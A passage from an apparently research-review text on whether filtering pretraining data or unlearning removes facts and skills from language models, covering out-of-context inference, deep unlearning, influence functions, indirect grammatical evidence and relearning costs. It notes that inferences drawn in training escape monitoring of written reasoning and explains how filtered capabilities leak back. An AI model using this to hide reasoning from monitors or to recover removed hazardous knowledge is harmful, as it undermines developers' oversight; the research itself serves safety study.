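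Accuracy varied erratically between functions. The model correctly defined the function that subtracts 1 about 65% of the time but almost never the one that adds 5, which it often defined as adding 1, 2 or 3. It struggled with functions that multiply and then add. In another version, the examples came from two unnamed functions, and the model picked the right pair more often than the baseline but still did poorly.

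The models seem to have drawn these conclusions during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in a prompt and left no room for written reasoning, GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline on the city and coin tasks. A developer monitoring a model's written reasoning therefore could not have seen the inference.

In 2024 the researchers thought that models were unlikely to infer anything dangerous in this way, because that would require much more complex reasoning. Their training sets also consisted almost entirely of hints, whereas in pretraining a few hints would be scattered among billions of unrelated sentences. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, and current models are far more capable than either.

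Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested a related inference with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. They trained it on descriptions of three invented chatbots: Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training text contained no examples of these behaviours. They then put sample answers in the prompt, as if GPT-4o had written them, and asked the model its name. GPT-4o reliably identified itself as Pangolin after a conversation in German, but it did poorly with the other two. It became less likely to say Axolotl after answers full of words beginning with vowels.

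The descriptions still had some effect. When Imran and colleagues trained the model on answers with more and more such words, it learned the behaviour more strongly if it had first trained on the description of Axolotl. Descriptions of a behaviour and examples of it can therefore reinforce each other, even when no text connects them.

A classifier that judges documents one at a time cannot stop leakage through scattered hints, such as distances that together identify a hidden city, because each distance is harmless by itself. A developer could delete every distance involving that city, but would have to know beforehand that the distances could identify it. Scattered hints also reveal general methods more readily than most facts. Each worked example is evidence for the rule behind it, and a guess about the rule can be checked against all the other examples, whereas most text has no bearing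 on a fact such as which viral vector works in non-dividing cells.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Some narrow facts do leak by inference, and for these a few retained facts can be enough. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of an invented woman, Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. A developer can remove this fact from a model, but if the model still knows that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone can work it out. (In real families, which include stepchildren, this would be a good guess and not a certainty.)

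To measure the problem, they invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 details such as birthplaces and jobs, and wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. Let *K* be the set of facts a model knows, *U* the facts that a developer removes, and Ω(*X*) everything that follows from a set of facts *X* under the rules. A fact *k* is then out of reach only if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U).$$

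Removing one relationship in this sense can require removing more than ten others. There is often a choice of which to remove, because a deduction fails if any one of the facts it relies on is missing.

Wu and colleagues trained four models on the invented families, then used four unlearning methods to try to make them forget 55 relationships, one at a time. No method made 80% of the necessary deletions on average while keeping 80% of the other facts. The best one kept 77%, so the model lost almost a quarter of its other knowledge about these people to forget a single relationship. The models forgot other family relationships more than birthplaces and jobs.

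This test counts a fact as recoverable if it follows logically from the remaining facts, whether or not the model would make the inference. That seems the right standard for a model that answers questions, because the person asking can make the final inference. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) uses a second language model in place of that person. The second model receives the related facts that the first model retains and judges whether the deleted fact follows from them.

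A developer who knows which facts support the target can choose more carefully what to delete. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, search a model for chains of facts that lead to the target and have a language model check that each chain supports it. They then find the set of deletions that breaks every chain while minimizing the model's total confidence in the deleted facts.

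Suppose a model should forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley, characters in the Harry Potter novels, are siblings. It could still infer this from either parent they share. It is 90% confident that Arthur is Ron's father and 70% confident that he is Ginny's. It is 80% confident that Molly is Ron's mother and 60% confident that she is Ginny's. Deleting all four facts removes a total confidence of 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 3.0. Deleting only the two about Ginny blocks both inferences and removes 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, though the model then no longer knows who Ginny's parents are.

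Wang and colleagues tested recent models with 27 and 31 billion parameters and found that deleting only the target left it easy to infer. Their selective deletions made the model forget it more thoroughly and did less damage than deleting every supporting fact. The search takes about 80 seconds per target. The method leaves intact any chain of supporting facts that the search misses, and some chains did not show up in the model's answers. The researchers found more of them by also looking for names in the activations of the model's middle layers.

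A filter could use the same approach, removing documents about the supporting facts as well as those about the target. A better classifier would help only after someone had worked out what the supporting facts were. The harm to the model's other abilities would depend on how much else relies on those facts. A laboratory result that people could discover only by experiment has few supporting facts to remove, and a family relationship has perhaps a dozen. Facts about addition and counting support multiplication, and a model needs them for almost everything else it does with numbers.

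## Which documents teach a fact and which teach a procedure

To remove the text that supports a fact or a skill, researchers must know which text that is. For the invented families, they could work this out by logic because they had written the rules of deduction. Nobody has such rules for identifying the documents that support arithmetic or grammar, so researchers estimate how much each document affected a trained model, or they delete documents, train again and test what the new model can still do.

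### Estimating the effect of one document

The most reliable way to measure what a document contributed is to train a second model without it and compare the two, but this requires a full training run for each document. An influence function estimates, from the trained model alone, how the weights would shift if the document counted for slightly more in training, and how much that shift would raise or lower the probability of a given answer.

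Let θ be the trained weights, $L(x, \theta)$ the model's prediction error on document *x*, and $f(\theta)$ the log-probability of the answer. The influence of *x* on the answer is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(x) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x, \theta).$$

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The gradient $\nabla L(x,\theta)$ has one number per weight, which measures how the error on the document would change if that weight increased. The minus sign reverses the gradient so that it points in the direction that reduces the error. *H*, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average error on the whole corpus curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the shift in the weights in directions that would quickly worsen predictions on other documents. Multiplying by $\nabla f(\theta)$ converts this shift into a change in the answer's log-probability. A positive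 result means giving the document more weight in training makes the answer more likely.

Suppose a model has a single weight *w* and trains on three documents with the values 1, 2 and 6. Its error on each document is half the squared distance between *w* and the value. The average error is lowest at the mean, so training ends at *w* = 3. *H* is 1, and the gradient for the third document is 3 − 6 = −3, so giving that document an extra weight of ε raises *w* by about 3ε. Each document makes up a third of the average, so deleting the third one corresponds to ε = −1/3, and the estimated new weight is 3 − 1 = 2. Retraining on the other two documents would actually give 1.5. The estimated change is in the right direction but too small, because deleting one of three documents is a large change. With millions of documents, this particular error becomes small.

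The formula is also less accurate for language models because it assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped error curve, which is not true of a neural network. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, therefore interpret influence as the trained model's response to a small nudge rather than as a prediction of what retraining would produce. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> for a model with 7 billion parameters, so researchers have to approximate it, which adds further error.

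Redundancy is the most serious weakness for questions about filtering. If 100 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may get a low score even though removing all 100 might remove the fact.

### Facts and simple mathematics in two models

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to compare how models recall facts with how they do simple mathematics. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. One factual question was about the height of the tallest mountain, and a harder one was about the year the Beinecke Library opened.

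The reasoning questions were of three types:

- Two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, for the smaller model.
- The slope of the line through two points, for both models.
- Equations such as 5*x* + 21 = 91, for the larger model.

The researchers chose problem types that the model could solve at least 80% of the time. The models wrote out their steps, and the influence scores apply to the whole written answer.

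Ranking an entire pretraining corpus for one question takes about as much computation as pretraining. Ruis and colleagues therefore ranked a sample of 5 million documents from the corpus, each 512 tokens long, for every question. They searched the 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01%, for the answer.

For factual questions, the researchers found the answer for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger model's more obscure ones. For reasoning questions, they also counted an answer if its steps appeared in separate documents, for example 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another, but they still found answers to only two of the smaller model's questions and none of the larger model's.

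For arithmetic, Ruis and colleagues could largely rule out that the sample lacked the answers. They searched a random part of the sample and found individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents ranked outside the top 500. So the model had trained on those steps but did not rely on them much. For slopes and equations, the same search found only three steps, so the missing answers are much weaker evidence for these two types of question.

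For the slope questions, the evidence is better for documents that did rank highly. Documents that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation, were among the top 100 by influence for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line, and another was an exam question whose correct option was the formula for the slope. Code was also far more common among the influential documents than in the whole corpus, but this was true of documents that made the answers less likely as well as those that made them more likely.

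### The same documents for every question

Documents that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others. Ruis and colleagues took each pair of questions and calculated the correlation between their scores across all 5 million documents. The scores were often clearly correlated when both questions required the same type of reasoning, and the correlation was strongest for slope questions with the larger model. There was usually no clear correlation between the scores for two factual questions.

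To check whether the correlation arose only because the reasoning questions looked alike, the researchers wrote control questions that resembled them but contained their own answers. One, for example, gives the slope of a line as −22 and then asks for the slope. The control questions mostly showed no correlation, though some of the correlation among the reasoning questions seemed to come from how the models laid out their steps.

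Individual documents had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. But the influence on reasoning answers was not spread more evenly across documents. With the larger model, the top documents accounted for a slightly greater share of the total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. Ruis and colleagues suggest this may be because a fact has to appear many times in the training data before a model memorises it, though they also consider noise a possible explanation. In one case, the top-ranked document had nothing to do with the question.

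Another limitation is that the method would have missed any rare document outside the sample that had a large influence on the arithmetic answers. Ruis and colleagues think such a document is unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, and the relevance of the documents they did find supports this view. They also ignored the models' post-training and measured influence through only some of the weights in each layer.

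The researchers checked the method by retraining, but only at the fine-tuning stage. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, some of which required counting or subtraction, and then repeated this with 2,000 examples removed. Accuracy was 57% when they removed examples at random and 38% when they removed the most influential ones, so influence scores can identify examples that matter. Doing the same with pretraining documents would have been extremely expensive, so nobody knows whether the Cohere models would have failed to calculate slopes without the documents ranked most influential.

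A filter for procedures might have caught many of those documents anyway. A page that gives the formula for a slope states the procedure, often under its usual name, even if it doesn't answer a particular question. Such a page is direct evidence, meaning training text that contains an instance of a rule or skill. Ruis and colleagues' results show that a filter for answers would miss the documents that teach the procedure, but not how much a model could learn from indirect evidence, which is text that helps a model learn a rule without containing an instance of it.

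### Deleting every example of a construction

Grammar is convenient for studying indirect evidence because software can find most sentences that contain a particular construction, and models small enough to retrain hundreds of times can learn a good deal of grammar. A common test pairs an acceptable sentence with a slightly altered, unacceptable one, such as "Craig explored that grocery store" and the same sentence ending in "stores". The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so random guessing scores 50%.

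In 2024, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues used such pairs to test a method called filtered-corpus training. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they deleted the sentences that directly illustrated it from a corpus of English Wikipedia text and trained a new model on the rest. They designed their filters to remove too much rather than too little. According to Dai and colleagues' summary, removing the direct evidence generally had modest effects, so the models must have learned the rules partly from other sentences.

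Three of the filters, however, deleted a construction only where it occurred with words from the test, so a corpus without "that store" could still contain "those products". For these three, the experiment shows that a model can apply a rule to new words, which is less surprising than learning a construction it has never seen.

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied one rare construction more closely, the word order in "a beautiful five days". It is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun, and English speakers more often say "five beautiful days". They trained models on a corpus of about 100 million words, roughly as much language as a person might encounter while growing up. Their software found the construction 2,448 times, in about 0.02% of the utterances.

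Their test was harder than a choice between two sentences. The model had to rank the correct phrase above four altered versions, which swapped the adjective and the number or left out one of the words. A model that chose at random in each comparison would succeed with probability $(1/2)^4$, or 6.25%. Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70%. Models trained without any of the detected instances scored 47%, so they kept

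$$\frac{47 - 6.25}{70 - 6.25} \approx 64\%$$

of the full models' lead over chance.

The filter probably missed some instances, which might have taught the models the construction. To test this, Misra and Mahowald replaced 300 of the 2,448 instances with a scrambled version, such as "a five beautiful days", to stand in for the missed ones, and trained models on the result. If a few hundred instances were enough to teach a word order, these models should have become better at the scrambled order. They barely improved, so missed instances probably do not explain the 47%.

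Misra and Mahowald then looked for the sentences that had taught the construction. They removed related constructions as well, keeping the total amount of text the same:

- Phrases such as "a few days", together with sentences that treat a quantity as singular, such as "five miles is a long way". There were 62,744 of these, and removing them made the unseen construction clearly less probable.
- Enough text to make numbers follow "a" or "an" as often as adjectives do. This affected 571,874 utterances and also had a large effect.
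- Phrases such as "the usual forty dollars fine", which look the most similar. Removing all 15,781 made almost no difference.

Removing 571,874 random utterances did less harm than either of the first two changes, so the loss of text alone cannot explain the effects. These results are discouraging for a developer, because removing the first group means deleting about 26 times as many sentences as contain the construction, and a developer would want to keep "a few days" in a model's English. The result for "the usual forty dollars fine" also shows that people can guess wrong about which text is related.

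### Finding the indirect evidence

Misra and Mahowald could test only the related constructions they had thought of. Dai and colleagues used influence functions to search for indirect evidence without first guessing what it would be. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and ranked every sentence by its influence on each of Patil and colleagues' 15 phenomena. They used the same filters to set aside the direct examples, then took the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus.

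They then removed these sentences and retrained. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for all 15 phenomena and in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The table gives average scores for five of the phenomena.

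| Acceptable sentence from the test | Full corpus | Without random sentences | Without influential sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Raymond is selling this sketch" | 94.1% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| "Jeffrey's sons are insulted by Tina" | 86.9% | 86.6% | 80.8% |
| "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer" | 73.6% | 76.5% | 64.2% |
| "Only Bill would ever complain" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 42.0% |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% |

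The largest losses are the hardest to interpret. A model that had only lost a rule should score about 50%, so a model that scores 6.3% now consistently chooses the wrong sentence. The full models had barely learned that rule. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the removal may only have shifted the models' preferences about the wording of the test. For the seven phenomena on which the full models scored above 85%, the extra loss was between 3.2 and 11.7 points, and the retrained models still scored between 78% and 92%. The researchers removed only the indirect evidence, so the retrained models still had the direct examples.

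Direct examples made up at most 34.1% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any phenomenon. These shares are low partly because the list is so long, since only five phenomena had as many as 60,000 direct examples in the corpus. But the list's length can't explain the 34.1%, because that phenomenon had over 400,000 direct examples. Direct examples were much more common among the 100 most influential sentences, where they made up 90% for one phenomenon and more than half for three others. A single direct example can therefore be very useful, even though most of the 60,000 sentences are indirect.

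The indirect evidence shared structure with the test sentences but little vocabulary. When Dai and colleagues removed the 60,000 sentences whose words best matched the test sentences, accuracy mostly stayed about the same. The influential sentences met some of the structural conditions in the filter for direct examples at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. For instance, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped with a rule about words like "themselves" in sentences with a more complicated subject.

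Some of this evidence was barely indirect. For example, "those products" counted as indirect evidence for "this sketch" because "products" was not on the filter's list of nouns. The researchers did not check a sample by hand to see how many direct examples the filter had missed.

The evidence was fairly specific to each rule. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another phenomenon's lowered it by 0.3 points. So a filter could remove some of the support for one rule without damaging the rest of the grammar, but only if someone had first trained a model on the unfiltered corpus and ranked every sentence.

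### When indirect evidence is not enough

Other experiments found much weaker generalisation. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, added invented words to 16 million words of Wikipedia text and varied how a small model met them. To learn that "wug" refers to a woman, for example, the model might train on one of these:

- The test sentence itself, "wug has devoted herself".
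- A sentence with the same structure and other words, "wug is painting herself".
- A sentence with a different structure, "wug judges her work".

The model generally learned from the test sentence itself. Sentences with the same structure but different words worked more slowly for four of the seven phenomena and failed for the other three even after 100 exposures. Sentences with a different structure rarely helped. For one phenomenon they made the model worse, apparently because it had learned that nothing follows the invented verb.

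This experiment and Misra and Mahowald's required different things of the model, so their results may not conflict as they seem to. Ordinary Wikipedia text already illustrated the rule that "herself" refers to a woman. The model lacked a fact about one new word, and at most 100 sentences in the corpus contained any information about it. When Oba and colleagues used invented nouns made from ordinary pieces of words, with a normal plural "s", the model scored between 81% and 91% on three of the phenomena without training on the nouns. It had learned the rule and could apply it once the spelling showed that a noun was plural. The failures may therefore be better evidence about how models learn facts than about how they learn rules.

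Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested whether language models can learn grammar rules that some linguists think children could not learn from what they hear. They trained models on 10 to 50 million words, about what a child hears by the age of five, with and without direct examples of the rules. Removing the examples had no consistent effect. One test covered which person a word like "herself" can refer to, and models of the usual modern design trained on 50 million words scored 65% without the examples and 62% with them.

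If removing direct examples has no effect, indirect evidence may be enough, or the model may learn little from either kind. Questions such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?" seem to be the second case. The models scored 54% with and without direct examples, barely above chance, whereas children around five score about 80%. Direct examples of these questions were also rare, at roughly 0.2% of sentences, so removing them changed little.

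Models trained at larger scale seem to learn such rules better. GPT-2, which trained on far more text, scored 79% on the same questions, and GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every part of the test. Both models' training data surely included direct examples, so we can't tell from these scores how much larger models learn from indirect evidence alone.

### From grammar to mathematics

The grammar experiments show that a model can learn a rule fairly well even after a filter has removed nearly every instance of it. The remaining text that helps the model learn the rule may share no distinctive words with it. Neither finding depends on anything specific to grammar, so the same could happen with a mathematical method.

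It is much less certain how often a model would learn a filtered method from indirect evidence. Every English sentence contains grammar, so any English corpus offers an enormous amount of potential indirect evidence about a grammatical rule. Mathematical methods vary in how much of this evidence exists for them. Many kinds of writing contain something similar to reasoning backwards from a goal, but little outside mathematics may resemble a specialised technique for solving one class of equations.

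The tests of rare phrases are also easier. A model can correctly prefer "a beautiful five days" to a scrambled version without being able to produce the phrase, but to multiply two numbers it has to generate the correct result, often through several steps. The small model that Lee and colleagues trained without multiplication questions remained bad at multiplication, although it had practised plenty of addition, a closely related operation. A rare phrase may be easier to learn because it recombines patterns the model already has, whereas multiplication requires a new sequence of operations.

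Tests on small models may underestimate how much indirect evidence helps larger ones. Dai and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the most influential text for larger models shares fewer words with the question. But they also cite a study in which training data affected small and large models in similar ways, so experiments on small models may still identify the right documents even if they give the wrong size for the effect.

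The most direct test would combine the two approaches. Researchers could remove every document that explains or uses the slope formula, retrain, and then rank the remaining documents by their influence on slope questions. Dai and colleagues needed about 5,700 hours on high-end chips to train 275 models of 67 million parameters, and Ruis and colleagues' smaller model was about 100 times larger than each of those. A smaller version of the test, with one procedure and a few medium-sized models, would still be feasible for a large company.

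Misra and Mahowald also divided the 2,448 instances of their construction into a varied half and a repetitive half, and trained separate models with each. Models learned the construction better from varied adjectives and nouns than from the same few words repeated, though varying the numbers made no difference. Examples of reasoning backwards from a goal are similarly varied, involving ovens, murders and building schedules. If the result carries over to such methods, a filter that removed the textbook explanations but missed these scattered uses would leave some of the most instructive examples in the corpus.

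## How long a filter delays a skill, and what regaining it costs

The grammar experiments show that a model can learn a rule from text that never illustrates it. Marosi and Antal measured how far such a model lags behind one trained on the full corpus and how quickly it catches up when given the missing examples, neither of which the grammar experiments show. They withheld single skills from models of up to 7 billion parameters trained on chess games, games of Othello, molecules written as text, nested brackets and ordinary web text.

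### Target thinning and background loss

Their main method, target thinning, keeps all the text but stops the model from learning to produce part of it. A chess model trains by predicting each next move in many games. Target thinning skips the weight update for a chosen share of the moves that exercise one skill. The model still uses those moves as context for predicting later ones, much as in Rathi and Radford's masking of medical tokens.

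In chess, the withheld skill was king safety. A player whose king is under attack ("in check") can legally only move the king, capture the attacker or put a piece in the way. The models were given only the moves, with no board or rulebook. Marosi and Antal added up the probability a model gave to legal replies and to moves that leave the king in check, then scored the model by the legal replies' share of that total.

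A model that has barely started training will be bad at king safety whatever its corpus contains. The researchers therefore compared models at the same background loss, which is the average error in predicting everything except the withheld targets. Background loss falls as a model trains, so it measures general progress. If a model gives the actual next token a probability *p*, its error is −ln *p*, measured in nats, so a probability of one half gives an error of 0.69 nats.

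Keeping only a tenth of the in-check targets delayed king safety by about 0.40 nats in models with 9.7 million parameters, meaning that background loss had to fall that much further before the thinned model scored 0.70. Skipping the same number of random moves caused no delay. For scores of 0.70 and above, the delay stayed between 0.29 and 0.49 nats as the models grew to 3 billion parameters. But each further reduction in loss takes more training than the last, so the same delay in nats can mean a much longer delay in training time.

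Thinning is artificial, but it resembles filtering fairly closely. When the researchers instead discarded whole games containing a check, the delay was 78–87% as long as with thinning that left the same share.

### Corpus support

Marosi and Antal call the contribution of the rest of the corpus to a skill its corpus support. They measure it relative to what the skill's own examples add. Let *f* be the share of targets kept and *t* the corpus support. Their formula assumes that the odds of a legal reply mix what the model learns from the two sources:

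$$\text{odds}(f) = f\,\text{odds}(1) + (1-f)\,\text{odds}(0).$$

Here odds(1) belongs to a model trained with all the targets and odds(0) to one trained with none, at the same background loss. Corpus support is defined so that odds(0)/odds(1) = *t*/(1 + *t*). Dividing the equation by odds(1) and taking logarithms gives the thinned model's deficit:

$$\ln \text{odds}(f) - \ln \text{odds}(1) = \ln\left(\frac{f+t}{1+t}\right).$$

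The unit of this difference in log odds is the logit. In the small chess models, corpus support was about 0.15 at a background loss of 2.8 nats and only about 0.015 at 1.85 nats. For a model that trained on none of the targets, *f* is 0, and the deficit grows from

$$\ln\frac{0.15}{1.15} \approx -2.0 \quad\text{to}\quad \ln\frac{0.015}{1.015} \approx -4.2.$$

Its odds of a legal reply are about 8 times lower than the fully trained model's at first and about 68 times lower later.

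This can happen even when the model without the targets improves. Suppose that in one position the fully trained model improves from odds of 10 to 1 to odds of 100 to 1. The formula then gives the other model odds of 1.3 to 1 at first and 1.5 to 1 later, so its probability of a legal reply rises from 57% to 60%. Similarly, in the real chess models, the overall odds of a legal reply grew fivefold with the targets and 1.5-fold without them over this stretch of training.

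The formula also shows how leftover examples limit what a filter can achieve. The table gives the deficit in logits for several values of *f*.

| Share of targets left | Corpus support 0.15 | Corpus support 0.015 | Limit as support approaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | −4.2 | none |
| 2% | −1.9 | −3.4 | −3.9 |
| 10% | −1.5 | −2.2 | −2.3 |
| 30% | −0.9 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

Early in training, a filter that leaves 2% of the targets is almost as good as a perfect one, because the model learns more from the rest of the corpus than from the remaining targets. Later, those targets matter much more. The deficit cannot exceed ln *f* however far the model progresses, so the last few percentage points of recall matter most in the most advanced models.

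These deficits are for a single position. The overall score moves by only 55–67% as much, because positions differ in difficulty. Adjusted for this, the formula predicted the results of 15 thinned chess models to within about 0.04 logits, without being fitted to them. It was off by 0.26 to 0.80 logits for five other skills and by 1.7 for one bracket skill, so outside chess it is a rough guide unless researchers fit it to each skill.

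Some of the corpus support came from a closely related rule, which forbids a player who is not in check from moving a piece that shields the king if the move would expose the king to attack. When the researchers also withheld the targets in positions of this kind, corpus support fell by 63%. Withholding random groups of positions reduced it by 33% or 19%, roughly in proportion to the number withheld. As with "a few days" and "a beautiful five days", a filter for only the original rule would have left the most useful related material in the corpus.

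### Chess without checks

Target thinning leaves the moves that answer a check in the text as context, and a model might learn from reading them. So Marosi and Antal also trained models only on games in which no check ever occurs, about 9% of all games. They tested these models at the first check in other games.

The models ranked the human player's move first among the legal replies in 65–68% of positions, compared with 68–71% for fully trained models. Picking a legal reply at random would score 29%, and always picking the most common one would score about 40%.

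This test overstates the models' ability because it ignores illegal moves. A general sense of good chess is enough to pick a strong move from a list of legal ones. When the choice wasn't limited to legal moves, the models trained on games without checks put only 45–52% of their probability on legal moves, compared with 85–91% for fully trained models.

Pairs of boards give a better measure of how much of the rule for answering check the models had learned. Each pair uses the same two moves, but one is legal only on the first board and the other only on the second, so a model that ignores the board cannot be right on both. The models that had never trained on a check were right on both boards in 65% of pairs at 9.7 million parameters and 78% at 163 million, compared with 93–97% for fully trained models. Counting each game only once lowers the 65–78% range to 57–72%. The models trained without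 checks had evidently learned a good part of what makes a reply to check legal from games that contained none.

The models had not learned to get out of check as a single rule, however. The researchers trained the smallest of these models on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which a player cannot block. On new knight checks, the probability of a legal reply rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, it fell from 39% to 35%. Training on blocks raised it to 89%. The researchers trained only one model on each kind of reply, but if the result is typical, someone who restores a few examples of a method may restore only the part that those examples illustrate.

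### What it costs to catch up

To measure how much training it takes to relearn the skill, Marosi and Antal took chess models trained without in-check targets and resumed training with those targets restored. They counted the tokens needed for legal moves to receive 60% of the probability, then divided that count by the number a model of the same size needs when starting from random weights.

From the most advanced checkpoint of each training run, the figure was only 0.10–0.78%, excluding 50 warm-up steps. The researchers needed the warm-up because the saved checkpoints lacked the running averages kept by the optimizer, the part of the training software that decides how far to move each weight. The warm-up contained none of the withheld targets, and including it raises the figure to 3.1–7.5%. The lower range is the better guide to how much material about the skill someone would need, and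 the higher one to how much training they would have to run.

A trained model might learn anything faster than a new one, so the researchers added a control. They shuffled the moves once and used that fixed shuffle to replace each correct reply with an unrelated move. This nonsense rule is just as regular as the real one, and new models learned the two equally fast, to within 6%. The trained models needed between 2.4 and 16 times as many tokens to learn the nonsense rule as the real one.

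The trained models still needed far fewer tokens than a new model to learn the nonsense rule. One 9.7-million-parameter model, for example, learned the real rule with 0.79% of the tokens a new model needed, and the nonsense rule with 12.7 times as many, or about 10%. General training had therefore cut the tokens needed for an arbitrary rule by roughly nine tenths, and for the real rule, what the model had already picked up about king safety cut the remainder by more than nine tenths.

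The share of the usual tokens needed to regain the skill fell steeply as models progressed. At the background loss where an ordinary chess model would just reach the 60% level, a model without the targets needed 30% of the usual tokens to catch up. Each further logit of improvement in the ordinary model cut this share about tenfold, to roughly 2% after one logit and 0.2% after two. The rate was almost the same for web text, while for molecules each logit cut the share about fourfold.

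The deficit can therefore widen even as the filtered model needs less training to close it. The deficit is measured against a model that keeps improving at king safety because it trains on it. The amount of training needed to close the deficit depends on how much the filtered model still has to learn, which shrinks as it gets better at following the position of every piece, even if it still plays illegal moves.

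Test scores do not reveal this change. Marosi and Antal tried to predict which of two models would need less training to learn the withheld skill, using pairs in which both models scored close to the minimum on it. Ranking the models by their own scores gave the right order for 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. Ranking them by how well an ordinary model scores at the same background loss gave the right order for 85%. A developer who gets the same poor score from a filtered model at two points in training may not notice that adding the skill now takes a tenth as much training.

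Filtering still delayed the skill longer than unlearning did. Chess models that had never trained on the targets needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the 60% level as models that had learned king safety and then unlearned it.

### A cheap fact and an unlearned rule

It would be convenient if general skills came back cheaply and facts did not. Two of the experiments do not fit that pattern.

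In a 7-billion-parameter web-text model, the researchers withheld the training targets that name a country's capital after a mention of the country. They restored these targets at six points in training, in each of two runs. From the last point, the model needed 1.8% of the usual tokens in one run and 1.1% in the other to give the right capital a probability of 20%. Fully trained models ended at 33% and 39%. From the second-to-last point, it needed 11% and 12%, and from the three earliest points it did not reach 20% within the budget. When the researchers assigned capitals to the wrong countries, the model furthest into training needed 12 times as many tokens as it did with the correct capitals, while a new model needed 1.3 times as many.

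The fact that Paris is the capital of France is not a narrow one, because much other text supports it. News reports mention Paris and the French government together, and the models still trained on statements of which country a city is in. They had probably connected most capitals with their countries and lacked only practice in naming them. A detail about a viral vector has little support of this kind, so the fact that the models relearned capitals with little training is weak evidence that they would relearn such a detail as easily.

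Ring closure shows the opposite problem. SMILES, a notation for molecules, marks a ring by writing the same digit where it opens and where it closes. Cyclohexane, a ring of six carbon atoms, is C1CCCCC1. A model trained without the closing digits did not pick up this rule from the rest of the notation, even though the rule is general and applies to an enormous number of molecules. The model gave the correct closing digit a probability of only 0.04% and assigned 74% to adding another atom.

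Two training steps after the closing digits returned, that probability was 36%, and after twelve it was 60%. Two steps contain roughly 3,400 ring closures, which is very little training. The model still read completed rings, so it had presumably been keeping track of open ones without ever being trained to write the closing digit. A model that fails completely at a skill can therefore be very close to acquiring it.

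The amount of training needed to relearn filtered information therefore seems to depend more on how much the model needs that information for other predictions than on how many documents state it or whether people would call it a fact or a method.

### Rust at 7 billion parameters

The Rust experiment filtered whole documents, which is closer to what a developer would do. The model trained with 3% of the usual Rust was 24 percentage points behind the unfiltered model at predicting Rust terms. Marosi and Antal then continued training the filtered model on the unfiltered corpus.

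The filtered model closed half the accuracy gap after 9.4 million tokens of ordinary text, which is 2.1% of the 450 million tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Closing three quarters of the gap took 3.4% of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach that level, and closing nine tenths took 13%. Rust makes up 0.22% of the corpus, so the first 9.4 million tokens contained about 21,000 tokens of Rust.

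These percentages understate how much Rust the filtered model needed, because it had already trained on about 259,000 Rust tokens that the filter missed. With those tokens included, it had used 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model when half the gap had closed, 13% at three quarters and 18% at nine tenths. That is still much less Rust, but the reduction was about eightfold instead of thirtyfold at three quarters, and between five- and sixfold instead of nearly eightfold at nine tenths.

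The filtered model took much longer to recover at writing working code than at predicting terms. The researchers asked both models to complete 212 short functions and tried to compile the results. When Rust returned to the training data, 18% of the filtered model's attempts compiled, against 45% for the unfiltered model. After 63 million tokens, the filtered model had closed more than three quarters of the gap in predicting terms, but only 17% of its attempts compiled. That share reached 37% only after 500 million tokens, about 13% of the model's original training, when the unfiltered model was at 41%. Both models wrote poor code, and fewer than 8% of their attempts passed the tests. Even so, a test of vocabulary alone would make the filter appear to have failed long before the model regained its earlier ability to use the language.

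Smaller models also needed little text to partly regain a whole subject. Of 12 models trained without astronomy, Rust or Chinese, 11 closed half the gap in the missing subject with 1.9–7.5% of the usual text. Only one closed three quarters of the gap in the time allowed.

### Stronger or weaker with scale

Rathi and Radford's best-known result, a 7,000-fold slowdown for their largest model, suggests that filters become more effective as models grow. Another of their results seems to suggest the opposite. When they trained their filtered models on medical papers, the larger ones needed fewer tokens, relative to the number used in pretraining, to catch up with their unfiltered counterparts.

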